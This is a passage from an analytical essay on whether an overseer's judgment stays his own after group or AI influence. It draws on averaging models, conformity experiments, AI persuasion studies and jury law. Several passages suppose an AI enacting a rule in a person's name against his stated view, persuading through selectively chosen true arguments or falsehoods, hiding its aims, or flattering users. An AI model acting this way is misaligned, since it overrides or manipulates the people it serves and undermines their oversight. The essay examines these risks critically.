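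Hugh would probably admit that his colleagues' views deserve some weight. Lehrer and Wagner think that if he then stays at 30, he is being inconsistent, because he is acting as though those views deserved none. So he averages. After one round he and his colleagues still disagree, though by less, and he still respects them, so he has the same reason to average again. Repeating this brings all four to 65. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, offer a sympathetic reading of the argument, on which it is close to contradictory to say that the rule deserves 30 although people one trusts on such matters put it at 80. Kelly (2006) describes Lehrer as leaving no room for rational disagreement among people who have the same information and even minimal respect for each other.

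If Hugh grants his colleagues these weights, hears them out, and still says 30, an AI that follows him and accepts the argument could conclude that he is committed to 65 whether he realises it or not. It could then put the rule into effect in his name, which would be alarming. *Consensus Interruptus* (Goodin 2001) raises a similar worry about communities. If all reasonable people of goodwill and patience eventually agree, then anyone who still dissents must lack reason, goodwill or patience. Goodin attacks Lehrer's proof to deny communities that excuse for intolerance.

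Martini and colleagues think the argument assumes its own conclusion. Refusing to average amounts to giving a weight of zero only for someone who already accepts that respect means averaging. Hugh could instead show respect by checking his colleagues' reasons carefully, even if he then decides that they are wrong this time.

Repeated averaging is even harder to justify. Hugh meant his starting view to count for 40 per cent of his own rating. It does after the first round, when he rates the rule 60, but it counts for only 31 per cent after the second round and eventually for 29. He has learned nothing more about hospital beds since the first round, and his colleagues' ratings have changed only because he influenced them. Martini and colleagues object that repeated averaging counts the same evidence more than once and rewards stubbornness. If each colleague had given Hugh a weight of 0.05 instead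 of 0.25, the consensus would have been 76, with Hugh's own weights unchanged.

A second round can provide new information. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, imagines that Ann sees Bob bring his opinion into line with Cara's. Ann knows that Bob can tell whether Cara is reliable, so she learns that Cara is worth listening to. Ann should then give Cara more weight, but the weights in the basic model are fixed.

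Respecting a colleague doesn't require this kind of average either. A weighted geometric mean would take Hugh to 54 in the first round instead of 60, and Martini and colleagues find no purely formal reason to prefer one mean to the other. They also cite research suggesting that people's perceived expertise usually doesn't correlate positively with their performance, so the colleague Hugh respects may not be the better judge.

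The colleagues' agreement may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Bradley compares two scientists who run separate experiments with two who run one experiment together. Their matching conclusions should move us more in the first case, but averaging doesn't explicitly account for the difference. Lehrer himself argued in *Social Consensus and Rational Agnoiology* (1975) that a consensus among experts is a reason to conform only if they weren't trying to agree. Hugh has a good reason to reconsider if three colleagues each arrived at 80 alone, but much less reason if they settled on 80 together to present a united front.

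Averaging can even leave out what a group knows. To adapt an example of Bradley's to the hospital, suppose the rule will work only if the forecasts are accurate and the wards can produce them in time. One doctor has established that the forecasts are accurate, another has established that the wards can produce them in time, and each puts the chance that both are true at 30 per cent. Once they share what they know, each should be certain of both, but any weighted average of their original estimates is still 30 per cent.

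These objections mostly concern disagreements about facts. Martini and colleagues think the model works better for disagreements about values, because there may be no fact to get right and the weights can represent how much people care about one another's preferences. Friends choosing a restaurant might keep averaging because they want to eat together. If one of them barely changes her preference, the others may learn how much she wants Thai food, or she may just be indifferent to what they want. Martini and colleagues reply that nobody could observe the difference, and that it doesn't affect whether the procedure is rational.

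That is reasonable for dinner, but they also let the weights include a wish to conform, to seem cultured or to avoid giving offence. Hugh might rationally move towards his colleagues for such reasons, and might even come to prefer what they prefer. His concern for his colleagues would then have influenced which patients get beds.

### What the share leaves out

An AI that knows only the ratings can estimate the colleagues' share by dividing how far Hugh moved by the initial gap between his rating and theirs. Bradley gives a formula of this kind for inferring respect from a change of opinion. Here the share is (56 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 52 per cent. If measured from the 38 that Hugh would have reached alone, it would be 43 per cent. Neither the share nor the gap from the solitary baseline shows why his rating moved.

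Other people's share of a verdict can be harmless even when it is 100 per cent. Suppose two friends have the same opinion until one makes a further observation. Bradley thinks the other should adopt the new opinion, provided she trusts her friend to have observed correctly. In the averaging model she would be giving her own view no weight, as if it were worthless, although she may think her judgment is perfectly good and only less informed.

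Hugh could be in her position. If a colleague showed him that the forecasts are nearly perfect, and that the old patients whom the rule turns away do just as well at a clinic next door, he might go straight to 80. The whole change would come from his colleague, but Hugh's values would be the same. He would still think it wrong to sacrifice the old, and he would have learned that the rule doesn't sacrifice them.

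A smaller influence can do more than a larger one to make the verdict someone else's. Suppose the survival figures take Hugh from 30 to 48. He also picks up, from the way his colleagues talk, a slightly lower regard for the years that old patients have left. He would reject this attitude if anyone spelled it out, but nobody does. It takes him from 48 to 56. Facts account for 18 of the 26 points he moved, but the borrowed attitude took him past 50.

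### Telling the routes apart

The ratings alone don't show what moved Hugh. Lehrer and Wagner meant their method to cover both probabilities and utilities, so it combines opinions about facts and opinions about values in the same way. In Bradley's example, Alice tells Bob how she ranks some restaurants. Bob may change his ranking because he wants her to enjoy the evening, because he knows she cares only about price and infers which places are cheap, or because he admires her taste. Hugh could respond to the senior doctor's 80 in any of these ways.

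One test is to list the new facts and arguments without the speakers' names and see whether they still persuade Hugh. This reverses what Wagner considers normal in group discussion, where attention "does (and should) shift" from the data to the person advocating it (quoted in Konzelmann Ziv's *Institutional virtue*, 2012). Everett's *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (2015) distinguishes two aims that help explain what the test measures. We may want to believe whatever is most probable given everything we know, including what other people think. Or we may want to base our beliefs only on objective evidence and argument, even if that makes them less likely to be true. Everett calls the second principle autonomy, and Hugh's response to the unsigned list shows what he would think if he followed it.

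Without names attached, the survival figures and the fairness argument would still move Hugh, but the senior doctor's statement that "the rule is right" would not. Neither would a remark about the promotions panel, because the list would include only facts and arguments about the rule. The test can be too strict, because who said something is sometimes evidence, as when the person vouching for the figures has audited them. Hugh also can't forget who spoke, so somebody would have to give him the list before the meeting, try it on a doctor much like him, or predict his response.

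The unsigned list doesn't distinguish facts from values, since the figures and the fairness argument both pass. Replacing the panel with people who know the same facts but have different values could help separate the two. Suppose the new colleagues have seen the survival figures but think every patient has an equal claim to a bed, and rate the rule 40. If Hugh moves because of his colleagues' ratings, the anchored model with the same weights predicts that he will settle at about 35. If the figures moved him, he should reach 56 with either panel. His actual rating would probably fall in between.

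A verdict that changes with the panel may still be the overseer's own. In the fairness history, the new panel might never have raised the argument that persuaded Hugh, or might have raised a better one against it. Replacing the panel shows that his values were open to influence, but not whether he made the resulting view his own.

With many participants, one can also check whether the people who learned most were the ones who changed their minds. James Fishkin, a political scientist who runs deliberative forums for citizens, argues in Cato Unbound's *Dissensus on Consensus* (2009) that the forums show this pattern. It would be good evidence that information matters, but it wouldn't rule out a change in values, since people who follow a discussion closely enough to learn from it may also absorb its assumptions.

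Another test is to tell Hugh who chose the evidence. If he learns that a colleague with a stake in the rule picked the survival figures from a much longer report, he may want to see the rest. If his rating falls as soon as he hears this, he had been relying on the selection being fair. If it doesn't, he may have good independent grounds, or he may not have understood how much a selection can hide.

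Carlsmith suggests, more generally, that it counts against a way of persuading someone if it would have worked whatever its content. A remark that the promotions panel likes the rule would have worked just as well for any rule the panel liked, whereas the survival figures could not have persuaded Hugh that the forecasts were worse than he thought.

Hugh would have followed the senior doctor down to 20 as readily as he followed her up to 56. That is some reason for suspicion, but it can be reasonable to follow a source in either direction. We are right to believe a thermometer whatever temperature it shows, for example, because the reading depends on the temperature. So when we apply this criterion, we also need to know whether the doctor would have recommended the rule however bad it was.

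Carlsmith sees other limits. People become attached to their families and home towns whatever these are like, and would have loved others had they been born elsewhere, but few of us think this makes those attachments illegitimate. Conversely, a corrupting influence may work because of its content, as his novel might. And if there is no independent truth about what a person should value, we can't make the usual complaint about persuasion that works for any conclusion, which is that it doesn't track the truth.

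### True arguments, chosen to persuade

The adviser in Christiano's exchange with Dai, who picks each remark for its effect, could pass most of these tests by saying only true and relevant things. Suppose there are twenty true considerations about the bed rule. Ten would each raise Hugh's rating by 4 points and ten would each lower it by 4, so hearing them all would leave it at 30. The meeting has time for seven. A colleague who wants the rule picks seven favourable ones, and Hugh's rating rises to 58. If the colleague had picked seven at random, it would have reached at least 50 only about 3 per cent of the time.

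Each of the seven points still moves Hugh when it appears on an unsigned list. People with different values may find all seven true and relevant if those are the only points they see. Each point persuades because of what it is about, so it seems to meet Carlsmith's criterion. We see the trick only if we apply the criterion to the colleague's method instead of her remarks. The same method of choosing seven points out of twenty would have worked just as well against the rule, and would have taken Hugh from 30 down to 2.

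Telling Hugh who chose the evidence helps, because he can then work out how much weight to give it. If his colleague would have found seven favourable points whatever the rule was like, Hugh learns only that seven exist. But he still doesn't know what the other thirteen points are. Letting someone who opposes the rule choose the next seven would help more, and would bring him back to 30. Fishkin similarly says of his forums that balance is hard to achieve without people who hold strong opinions, and that such people inform the others even if they never change their own minds.

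The arguments a group hears can be selective even when no one is scheming. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement* simulates groups whose members have limited information and different interests. Some groups consist of "advocates", who argue for the options they expect to benefit from, and others of "diplomats", who do the same but will argue for a second-best option to avoid disagreement. When information is limited, a group can reach a consensus even though its members would be fundamentally divided if they had complete information. In Hugh's meeting, three considerate people might each leave out the point most likely to start an argument, and everyone would be pleased with the resulting agreement.

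### Where the split between facts and values breaks down

Even with a complete record of the meeting, it may be impossible to say how much of the 26-point rise in Hugh's rating came from facts. Suppose his rating is 100 × p × v, where p is his confidence that the forecasts are good enough and v is how far he accepts that patients with more years ahead should come first, both from 0 to 1. He begins with p = 0.5 and v = 0.6, which gives 30. By the end of the afternoon p is 0.8 and v is 0.7, which gives 56.

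The change in p alone would have taken him to 48, and the change in v alone to 35. Neither would have been enough for the AI to act. Separately, the changes add 18 and 5 points, but together they add 26. The extra three points come from the combination, and any rule for dividing them between facts and values is a convention. If we count the facts first, they account for 18 points and the values for 8. If we count the values first, they account for 5 points and the facts for 21.

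People's values also affect which facts they present. Suppose 100 patients survive under the present rule, with 900 years of life left in total, and 90 survive under the new rule, with 1,400 years left in total. A colleague who puts only the years on a slide hasn't said anything false or mentioned fairness, but Hugh may leave the meeting judging the rules by years of life, when he used to judge them by how many patients survive. A panel with different values would help, since one of its members would probably ask how many people had died.

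Martini and colleagues discuss a similar mixture of facts and values in academic hiring. There may be facts about which candidates are strongest and weakest, but disputes over the best one often depend on how much people value each candidate's field. These values can also affect whom committee members trust. For example, a formal epistemologist may give more weight to a logician's opinion than to an ethicist's. Martini and colleagues recommend separating the factual and evaluative parts where possible, but expect this to be difficult.

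Sometimes learning a fact and changing a value seem to be a single event. Suppose Hugh spends an hour with an 85-year-old patient and hears how she fills her days. He learns about her life, and the years she has left come to matter more to him. To separate the two changes, we would have to imagine Hugh understanding just as well what those years were like for her, but caring about them no more than before.

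## What do experiments show that discussion does to people's judgments?

Hugh's meeting and the weights that took him from 30 to 56 are invented, but psychologists and political scientists have measured real changes of this kind since the 1950s, usually by comparing people's judgments before and after they hear from others. These experiments show fairly precisely how far people move. It is harder to tell from them whether the new judgment is the person's own, because someone who came to agree and someone who gave in may give the same answer.

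### Going along with a wrong answer

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), tested 123 male college students on questions with obvious answers. Each student joined a group whose other members were secretly working for Asch, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, and the student answered after hearing nearly all of them.

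The students gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of those rounds. People who judged the same lines without hearing anyone else made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. But about a quarter of the students never gave in, and about another quarter gave in at least eight times.

To see how much depended on speaking in front of the group, Asch had 14 other students write their answers while everyone else still answered aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the earlier rate. This suggests that most of the original errors were answers people would give aloud but wouldn't write down. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because nearly all of the 14 expected the experimenter to compare their answers with the group's, so writing wasn't fully private. The sample was also small. Still, a rating that Hugh enters in private is probably better evidence of what he thinks than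 one he announces to the room.

Asch interviewed the students straight afterwards and found that they had given in for different reasons. Some deferred to the group because they had decided it must be right. One of them, who erred ten times, said of his own choices, "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right." Privacy wouldn't have changed his answers, because he believed them. Others complied, as in the career history. They knew the group was wrong but agreed because they couldn't bear to stand out. A very few seemed not to notice that they had given in, though Asch doubted that they literally saw the lines differently.

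The interviews also suggest that people underestimate how often they give in. The student who erred ten times remembered going along with the group in four to six cases, and another who erred eight times remembered doing so in three or four. Two interviews are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to rely entirely on asking Hugh how far his colleagues influenced him.

Later experiments suggest that people also conform to a group on political questions, although one student told Asch that he would probably have held out on such a question. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line task in Bern with 210 participants. The error rate was 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid people for correct answers. Participants also heard the rest of the group answer political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, and the conformity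 rate was 38 per cent.

Franzen and Mader also describe an early experiment by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield. When people answered alone, 19 per cent agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Under group pressure, 58 per cent agreed, even though they answered anonymously. The samples were small (40 and 50 people), but the result makes sense because people can't settle a question about free speech by looking, as they can when judging the length of a line. Other people's answers may seem to be some of the best evidence available, so answering anonymously removes less of the group's influence than it does with lines.

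The participants in these experiments didn't discuss anything, but in Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, some of the 58 participants discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Others read information that contradicted their initial opinion. In the discussion group, 38 per cent changed their minds, compared with 8 per cent of the readers.

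This complicates the data history, because Hugh may sincerely believe that the survival figures changed his mind, even though reading them at his desk wouldn't have. But the discussions may have contained better arguments than the written material, and the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

### When everyone already agrees

Asch's groups drew people away from what they thought, but groups can also push people further in a direction they already favoured, which researchers call group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

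*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same three researchers, adds that discussion among like-minded people made even their anonymous statements of opinion more extreme and more alike, so they were not just performing for the group. Sunstein (2009) describes French citizens who tended to like their president and distrust American intentions over foreign aid, and who felt both more strongly after talking to one another.

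Suppose Hugh had discussed the bed rule with three fellow sceptics instead, and his rating had fallen from 30 to 15. He would pass most of the tests of autonomy, since nobody pressed him, he could defend the result, and he would enjoy watching a recording of the meeting. He would also have moved further towards his own values. Yet his 15 would depend on who was in the group as much as his 56 did. An AI that checked only whether discussion had moved Hugh against his initial view would miss this influence.

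It is less clear that the influence makes the 15 any less his. A like-minded group tends to know many arguments for its own side and few for the other. If that is why its members become more extreme, they are responding to reasons, but to a one-sided set. The effect is much like that of the colleague who picks seven favourable considerations out of twenty, though here nobody has to select them deliberately. But members may also move because they want to look like good liberals or good conservatives. The Colorado results are compatible with either explanation.

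Sometimes the form of the question gives one side an advantage in discussion, whoever takes part. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 jury-eligible people. When the juries set sums of money, they systematically chose more than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award have an advantage in discussion over arguments for a lower one.

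The bed rule might have an advantage of this sort, because it is easier to speak up in a meeting for 500 extra years of life than for the less definite idea that every patient has an equal claim to a bed. If so, an honest discussion among doctors with mixed views could still tend to raise ratings. But a jury's award is a group verdict, so the comparison shows how the award differed from what the jurors had thought beforehand, but not what each of them privately thought by the end.

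Experienced judges' votes also depend on which judges they sit with. Panels of three judges decide most cases in the US federal courts of appeals. Sunstein and others have found that Democratic appointees vote more liberally when they sit with two other Democratic appointees than when they sit with two Republican ones, and that Republican appointees likewise vote more conservatively when they sit with two other Republican appointees. In many areas of law, the party of the president who appointed a judge's two colleagues predicts the judge's vote at least as well as the party of the president who appointed the judge.

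These decisions have real consequences, which makes them a useful check on experiments with students. But the voting record is the same whether an outnumbered judge votes with the others because of a good argument, because they trust a colleague who knows that area of law, or because they still disagree but decide that a dissent that can't change the result isn't worth writing.

### What happens in a well-run discussion

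Fishkin developed Deliberative Polls in the 1980s to get the benefits of discussion without most of these problems. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small moderated groups and puts questions to competing experts. Everyone then answers the questionnaire again, anonymously. The organisers don't ask the groups to agree, and they discourage votes and shows of hands.

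Across 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants, the average person's answer moved by about 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Hugh's 26 points would be only a little more than average. Because people moved in both directions, the average opinion of a whole sample changed by only about 9 points. Some of the individual movement is probably noise, since few people give exactly the same answer twice.

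The same polls are a good test of whether groups distort their members' views. They included 372 small groups and 139 issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Critics of deliberation expect members to become more alike, move towards an extreme, and drift towards the views of the more advantaged members. If social pressure caused most of the changes, each of these should have happened much more than half the time.

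| Possible distortion | How often it happened | Average change on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Members' views become more alike | 59.5% | Spread (standard deviation) falls by 1.3 points |
| The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | 2.2 points the other way, towards the middle |
| The group's average moves towards the views of its male, richer or better-educated members | 45% to 48%, depending on the kind of advantage | From 1.5 points away from those views to 0.8 points towards them |

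Most groups were close to zero on all three measures, so the averages don't mainly reflect large shifts in opposite directions cancelling out. More and less advantaged members also moved towards each other, and for each kind of advantage considered separately, the advantaged moved slightly further. Alice Siu, who studies these forums, concludes that inequalities in skill and status don't become inequalities of influence when the discussion has the right structure. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, report broadly similar findings for small groups in a large randomised experiment.

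Weighing the merits seems to me the most likely explanation for much of the change in participants' judgments, but the evidence for it is indirect. Ideally, we would compare each person's judgment after discussion with what they would think after unlimited information and reflection, but nobody can observe that. The absence of three bad patterns makes good reasoning more likely, but doesn't show that any particular person reasoned well.

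The measure of domination compares men with women, richer people with poorer ones, and better-educated people with the rest. It could miss the senior doctor's influence on Hugh, because the two may not differ much in any of these respects. She influences him because he has respected her for twenty years, a history that randomly chosen strangers don't share. Hugh's meeting also lacks most of the features that seem to protect a Deliberative Poll. His three colleagues agree with one another, nobody has supplied a balanced briefing, and his rating decides whether the AI puts the rule into effect.

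Researchers have found that participants gain knowledge from these events, for example in a Danish poll on the euro. Marina Lindell notes that people who know less tend to change their opinions more. Information may be persuading them, since they have the most to learn, or they may be deferring to people who sound better informed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) gives some support to the first, more favourable explanation, because it links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments.

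### Talking it over with an AI

If Deliberative Polls are a respectable way to change people's minds, do conversations with an AI change them in the same way? In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 policy proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people in the United States each chat with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers told people to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not instruct the model to persuade them.

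The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the Deliberative Polls. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so the content of the discussion seems to have mattered. Hewitt and colleagues treat the match as initial evidence that the influence was desirable, but acknowledge that an AI might reach similar results by quite different means.

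The match is also between averages across many people. An AI could move average opinion in the same direction as a poll while persuading some individuals with good arguments and wearing others down. People's views became more alike in the polls, but not after the AI conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, though the rise wasn't reliably larger than among the people who talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the AI conversations.

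Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. If they are right, an AI assistant could strengthen Hugh's doubts about the bed rule, as the Boulder groups strengthened their members' views, even if he talked to no one else.

Participants' impressions of the conversation didn't reliably indicate how much it changed their views. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most questions about how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversation was, but talking to it changed their views about as much as talking to the others did. So Hugh's report that an AI adviser was tedious wouldn't show that his judgment was unaffected.

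An AI that tries to persuade has much larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They raised people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI raised them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

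For an overseer who decides by a cut-off, the number of people who switched sides matters even more. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI also got people to give an extra 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with an extra 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

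The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had returned for coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

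People also couldn't tell when the AI or the human was telling them falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). So a conversation full of errors may feel just like the data history. Hugh would learn many apparent facts, change his rating because of them, and be able to repeat them to anyone who challenged him. He might pass Westlund's test of being ready to answer for his view and still fail Dworkin's, because his change of mind would rest on misinformation.

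Most of the effect then wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Suppose Hugh, who would have reached 38 alone, responded like the average participant. He would say about 51 after the conversation and about 40 by the following year, but the AI would have put the bed rule into effect on the day he said 51.

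The fading counts against treating a rating Hugh gives straight after a persuasive conversation as his considered judgment, since he might not give the same rating once the conversation is no longer fresh. But it doesn't show that the 51 was never his, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and in ten months they hear plenty of arguments for the other side.

AI has beaten debaters and fundraisers at persuasion. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

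An AI adviser that hid its aims would threaten ownership more than an advertisement does, because Hugh knows to be wary of an advertisement but wouldn't know to question the adviser's motives.

An AI can also take part as a mediator instead of an advocate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had an AI use group members' written opinions to draft statements the members could jointly support. This is useful when a group needs a shared position, but it brings back the problem of compromise for Hugh. He might endorse a statement as a fair summary of what four doctors can accept and still think that the rule it supports is wrong.

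### Would people stand by the change?

These experiments recorded whether people's judgments changed, and some recorded whether people thought the conversation had changed them. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, for example, about 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said it had. Those people noticed an influence, but they could have been grateful for it or annoyed by it. None of the experiments applied Christman's test, which is whether people would stand by a view once they knew how they had come to hold it.

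Asch told the students during the interview that the rest of the group had been instructed to give wrong answers, and talked to them about it. One, who had begun to suspect the trick, said he wished he'd "had the guts" to stick to his own answers. Another laughed, called it a dirty trick and admitted that the group had influenced him towards the end, but maintained that he had mostly said what he thought was right. A third seemed guilty and couldn't admit that he had given in. Asch reports that many of those who yielded dwelt on the few occasions when they hadn't, while others played down the episode and refused to think about it.

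These reactions suggest that a person's response to learning the truth doesn't reliably show whether the judgment was their own. Someone may stand by a judgment out of embarrassment, for instance. Asch also didn't count how many students disowned their answers, and the count would have been hard to interpret. When he revealed that the others had been acting, he also revealed that the group's answers were wrong. Nearly anyone would take back a wrong answer about the length of a line, however they had arrived at it.

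Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment on a related question with more than 1,500 Americans. Labelling a message about public policy as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, though most participants believed the label. People may therefore not mind if an AI changes their views. But participants learned from the label only who had written the message, not how the writer had chosen the arguments or whether they were true.

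In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied whether 1,800 people in the United States and Britain regard such outreach as legitimate. They report that people judge political outreach more harshly when it tries to persuade and when it uses AI. But people can object to a practice in general and still be content with an opinion they formed because of it.

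The persuasion experiments could be extended to test whether participants stand by their new ratings once they learn how they were persuaded. After the second rating, the researchers could show each participant the AI's instructions and a list of its false claims, then ask for a third rating and whether the participant was content with how the change had come about. Participants who had heard only true claims would be the most informative. They would have no false claims to correct, so if they took back their new ratings, they would be objecting to how the AI had persuaded them.

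## How does the law keep a verdict each person's own after group discussion?

Courts face the same difficulty as these experimenters, because a juror who was persuaded and a juror who gave in both say "guilty". Courts also have to act on the verdict, sometimes by sending someone to prison. Over the centuries they have developed rules for this, mostly without trying to find out what anyone was thinking. American jury law is the most detailed example, and the law on guarantees, government officials and disabled people's decisions deals with similar problems.

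### Decide for yourself, but not by yourself

In a federal criminal trial in the United States, all twelve jurors must agree, yet the verdict is supposed to be each juror's own. Judges explain this using model wording such as *6.19 Duty to Deliberate*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Each juror must decide the case individually, but only after considering all the evidence, discussing it fully with the others and listening to their views. Jurors should change their minds if the discussion persuades them, but they shouldn't make a decision "simply because other jurors think it is right" or give up an honest belief about the evidence just to reach a verdict.

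This instruction rules out a solitary baseline, since a juror who decided alone and refused to listen would disobey it. It allows conviction and forbids compromise and compliance. It is less clear about deference. A juror can't adopt the majority's view just because most jurors hold it, but the instruction doesn't specify whether that view should be given any weight.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Allen v. United States* (1896) that a jury's verdict should reflect each juror's own opinion. At Allen's third murder trial, the jurors returned to the courtroom during deliberations, apparently for more guidance. The judge told them that the verdict had to be each juror's own. But he added that if most of them favoured conviction, a dissenter should consider whether his doubt was reasonable when it had not swayed so many equally honest and intelligent jurors. If most favoured acquittal, the minority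 should likewise question their own judgment.

The Court approved these instructions in two paragraphs, and nobody had filed a brief on Allen's behalf. It reasoned that juries exist to reach unanimity by comparing views, so a juror who finds that a large majority disagrees with him should listen "with a distrust of his own judgment".

This is sensible up to a point, as it was for the diner whose sum differed from her nine friends'. But the judge in *Allen* told only the minority to doubt themselves, though the majority had also learned that honest and intelligent people disagreed with them. Agreement among eleven jurors is also weaker evidence when they have spent hours persuading one another than when each reached the same view alone. And some of Asch's students gave wrong answers because they reasoned much as the judge recommended.

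Lawyers call the stronger versions of this instruction "dynamite charges" because they can blast a verdict out of a deadlocked jury. The Ninth Circuit's *6.25 Deadlocked Jury* recommends caution and offers judges two milder versions. One leaves out the comparison with the majority. The other asks jurors on both sides to reconsider and reminds them that they don't have to reach a verdict. It also suggests that they have a different juror lead the discussion, or swap sides and argue for each other's positions. Swapping sides seems an improvement on *Allen*, because a holdout who argues the majority's case may discover reasons for it, which he wouldn't get from a reminder that he is outnumbered.

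### When encouragement becomes coercion

In *Lowenfield v. Phelps* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a judge may press a deadlocked jury to agree. A Louisiana jury had convicted a man of three first-degree murders and was deciding between death and life imprisonment. If the jurors couldn't agree, the judge would impose a life sentence. When they reported that they were stuck, the judge had each of them write down their name and whether more discussion would help. Eight said yes and four said no. Some jurors had misunderstood the question, so the judge reworded it slightly, and then eleven said yes. The judge reminded them to listen to one another without surrendering their honest beliefs, and thirty minutes later they returned a death sentence.

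The majority upheld the sentence. It said a defendant is entitled to the jury's "uncoerced verdict", and that whether a jury was coerced depends on all the circumstances. In its view, the judge had asked only whether more discussion would help, not how anyone would vote, and the reminder hadn't singled out the minority. The quick verdict suggested possible coercion, but the defence lawyer had seen what happened and hadn't objected.

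Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that a deadlock meant a life sentence, so a juror who wanted to stop talking was in effect accepting that sentence. In the second poll, one juror had disagreed with all the others, and the judge had that juror's name. Anyone in that position would have taken the reminder personally. Marshall seems right, because the majority's argument requires the two questions to be independent, and the judge had told the jurors four times what would happen if they failed to agree.

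Courts are stricter when a judge asks how the jury is divided on the verdict itself. In the Ninth Circuit, if the judge asks this and then urges the jurors to continue, that is automatically coercive. Even if the judge learns of the split by accident, the conviction can't stand if the judge knows who the holdouts are, each holdout knows that the judge knows, and they could take the instruction to continue as aimed at them.

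Courts accept that jurors usually know which of them is holding out. They worry more about the judge, who has power over the jurors. Hugh's three colleagues all know that he rated the bed rule 30, and that alone is no more objectionable than jurors knowing who the holdout is. But if one of the three sits on the promotions panel, her position is closer to a judge's than to a fellow juror's, and even a mild remark from her that they should all try to agree might be coercive.

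### Asking each juror in turn

Before a verdict becomes final, either side can ask the judge to poll the jurors, which means asking them in open court whether the verdict is theirs. Since 1998, *Rule 31. Jury Verdict* of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has required judges to ask each juror individually. The drafting committee explained that a juror forced into the verdict by the others might not speak up if the judge questioned everyone together. If a juror disowns the verdict, the judge can send the jury back to deliberate or declare a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict.

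*United States v. Tanisha Banks* (Sykes, 2020) describes a jury poll in which one juror did not clearly confirm the verdict. Banks was a mail clerk on trial for helping to plan the robbery of her own post office. After four hours of deliberation, at about 8.45 p.m., the jury found her guilty. The first four jurors polled confirmed the verdict. When the judge asked Juror 32 whether it was his verdict, he answered, "Forced into." The judge asked again, and he said, "I suppose so." When the judge asked a third time, he said he didn't know how to answer, and then said he needed more time. The judge polled the remaining jurors, which showed that Juror 32 was the only dissenter, and sent the jury back to deliberate at 9.06. Twenty-nine minutes later the jury again found Banks guilty, and Juror 32 confirmed the verdict.

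The appeals court threw out the conviction. It criticised the judge for pressing Juror 32 after he had made his position clear, for finishing the poll, and for leaving out the usual reminder not to surrender an honest belief. The hour was also late, and only Juror 32 was keeping everyone from going home.

The court never established what changed Juror 32's mind, and he may have found a good argument in those 29 minutes. The court asked only whether the situation, from a juror's position, created a clear risk of coercion. It treated his actual state of mind and the judge's intentions as irrelevant. So even if a juror says in public, when asked individually, that a verdict is their own, a court may still refuse to rely on that statement. This supports asking Hugh whether he means his 56, but it also suggests that asking him three times in front of his colleagues would make his answer less informative.

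### Why courts stay out of the jury room

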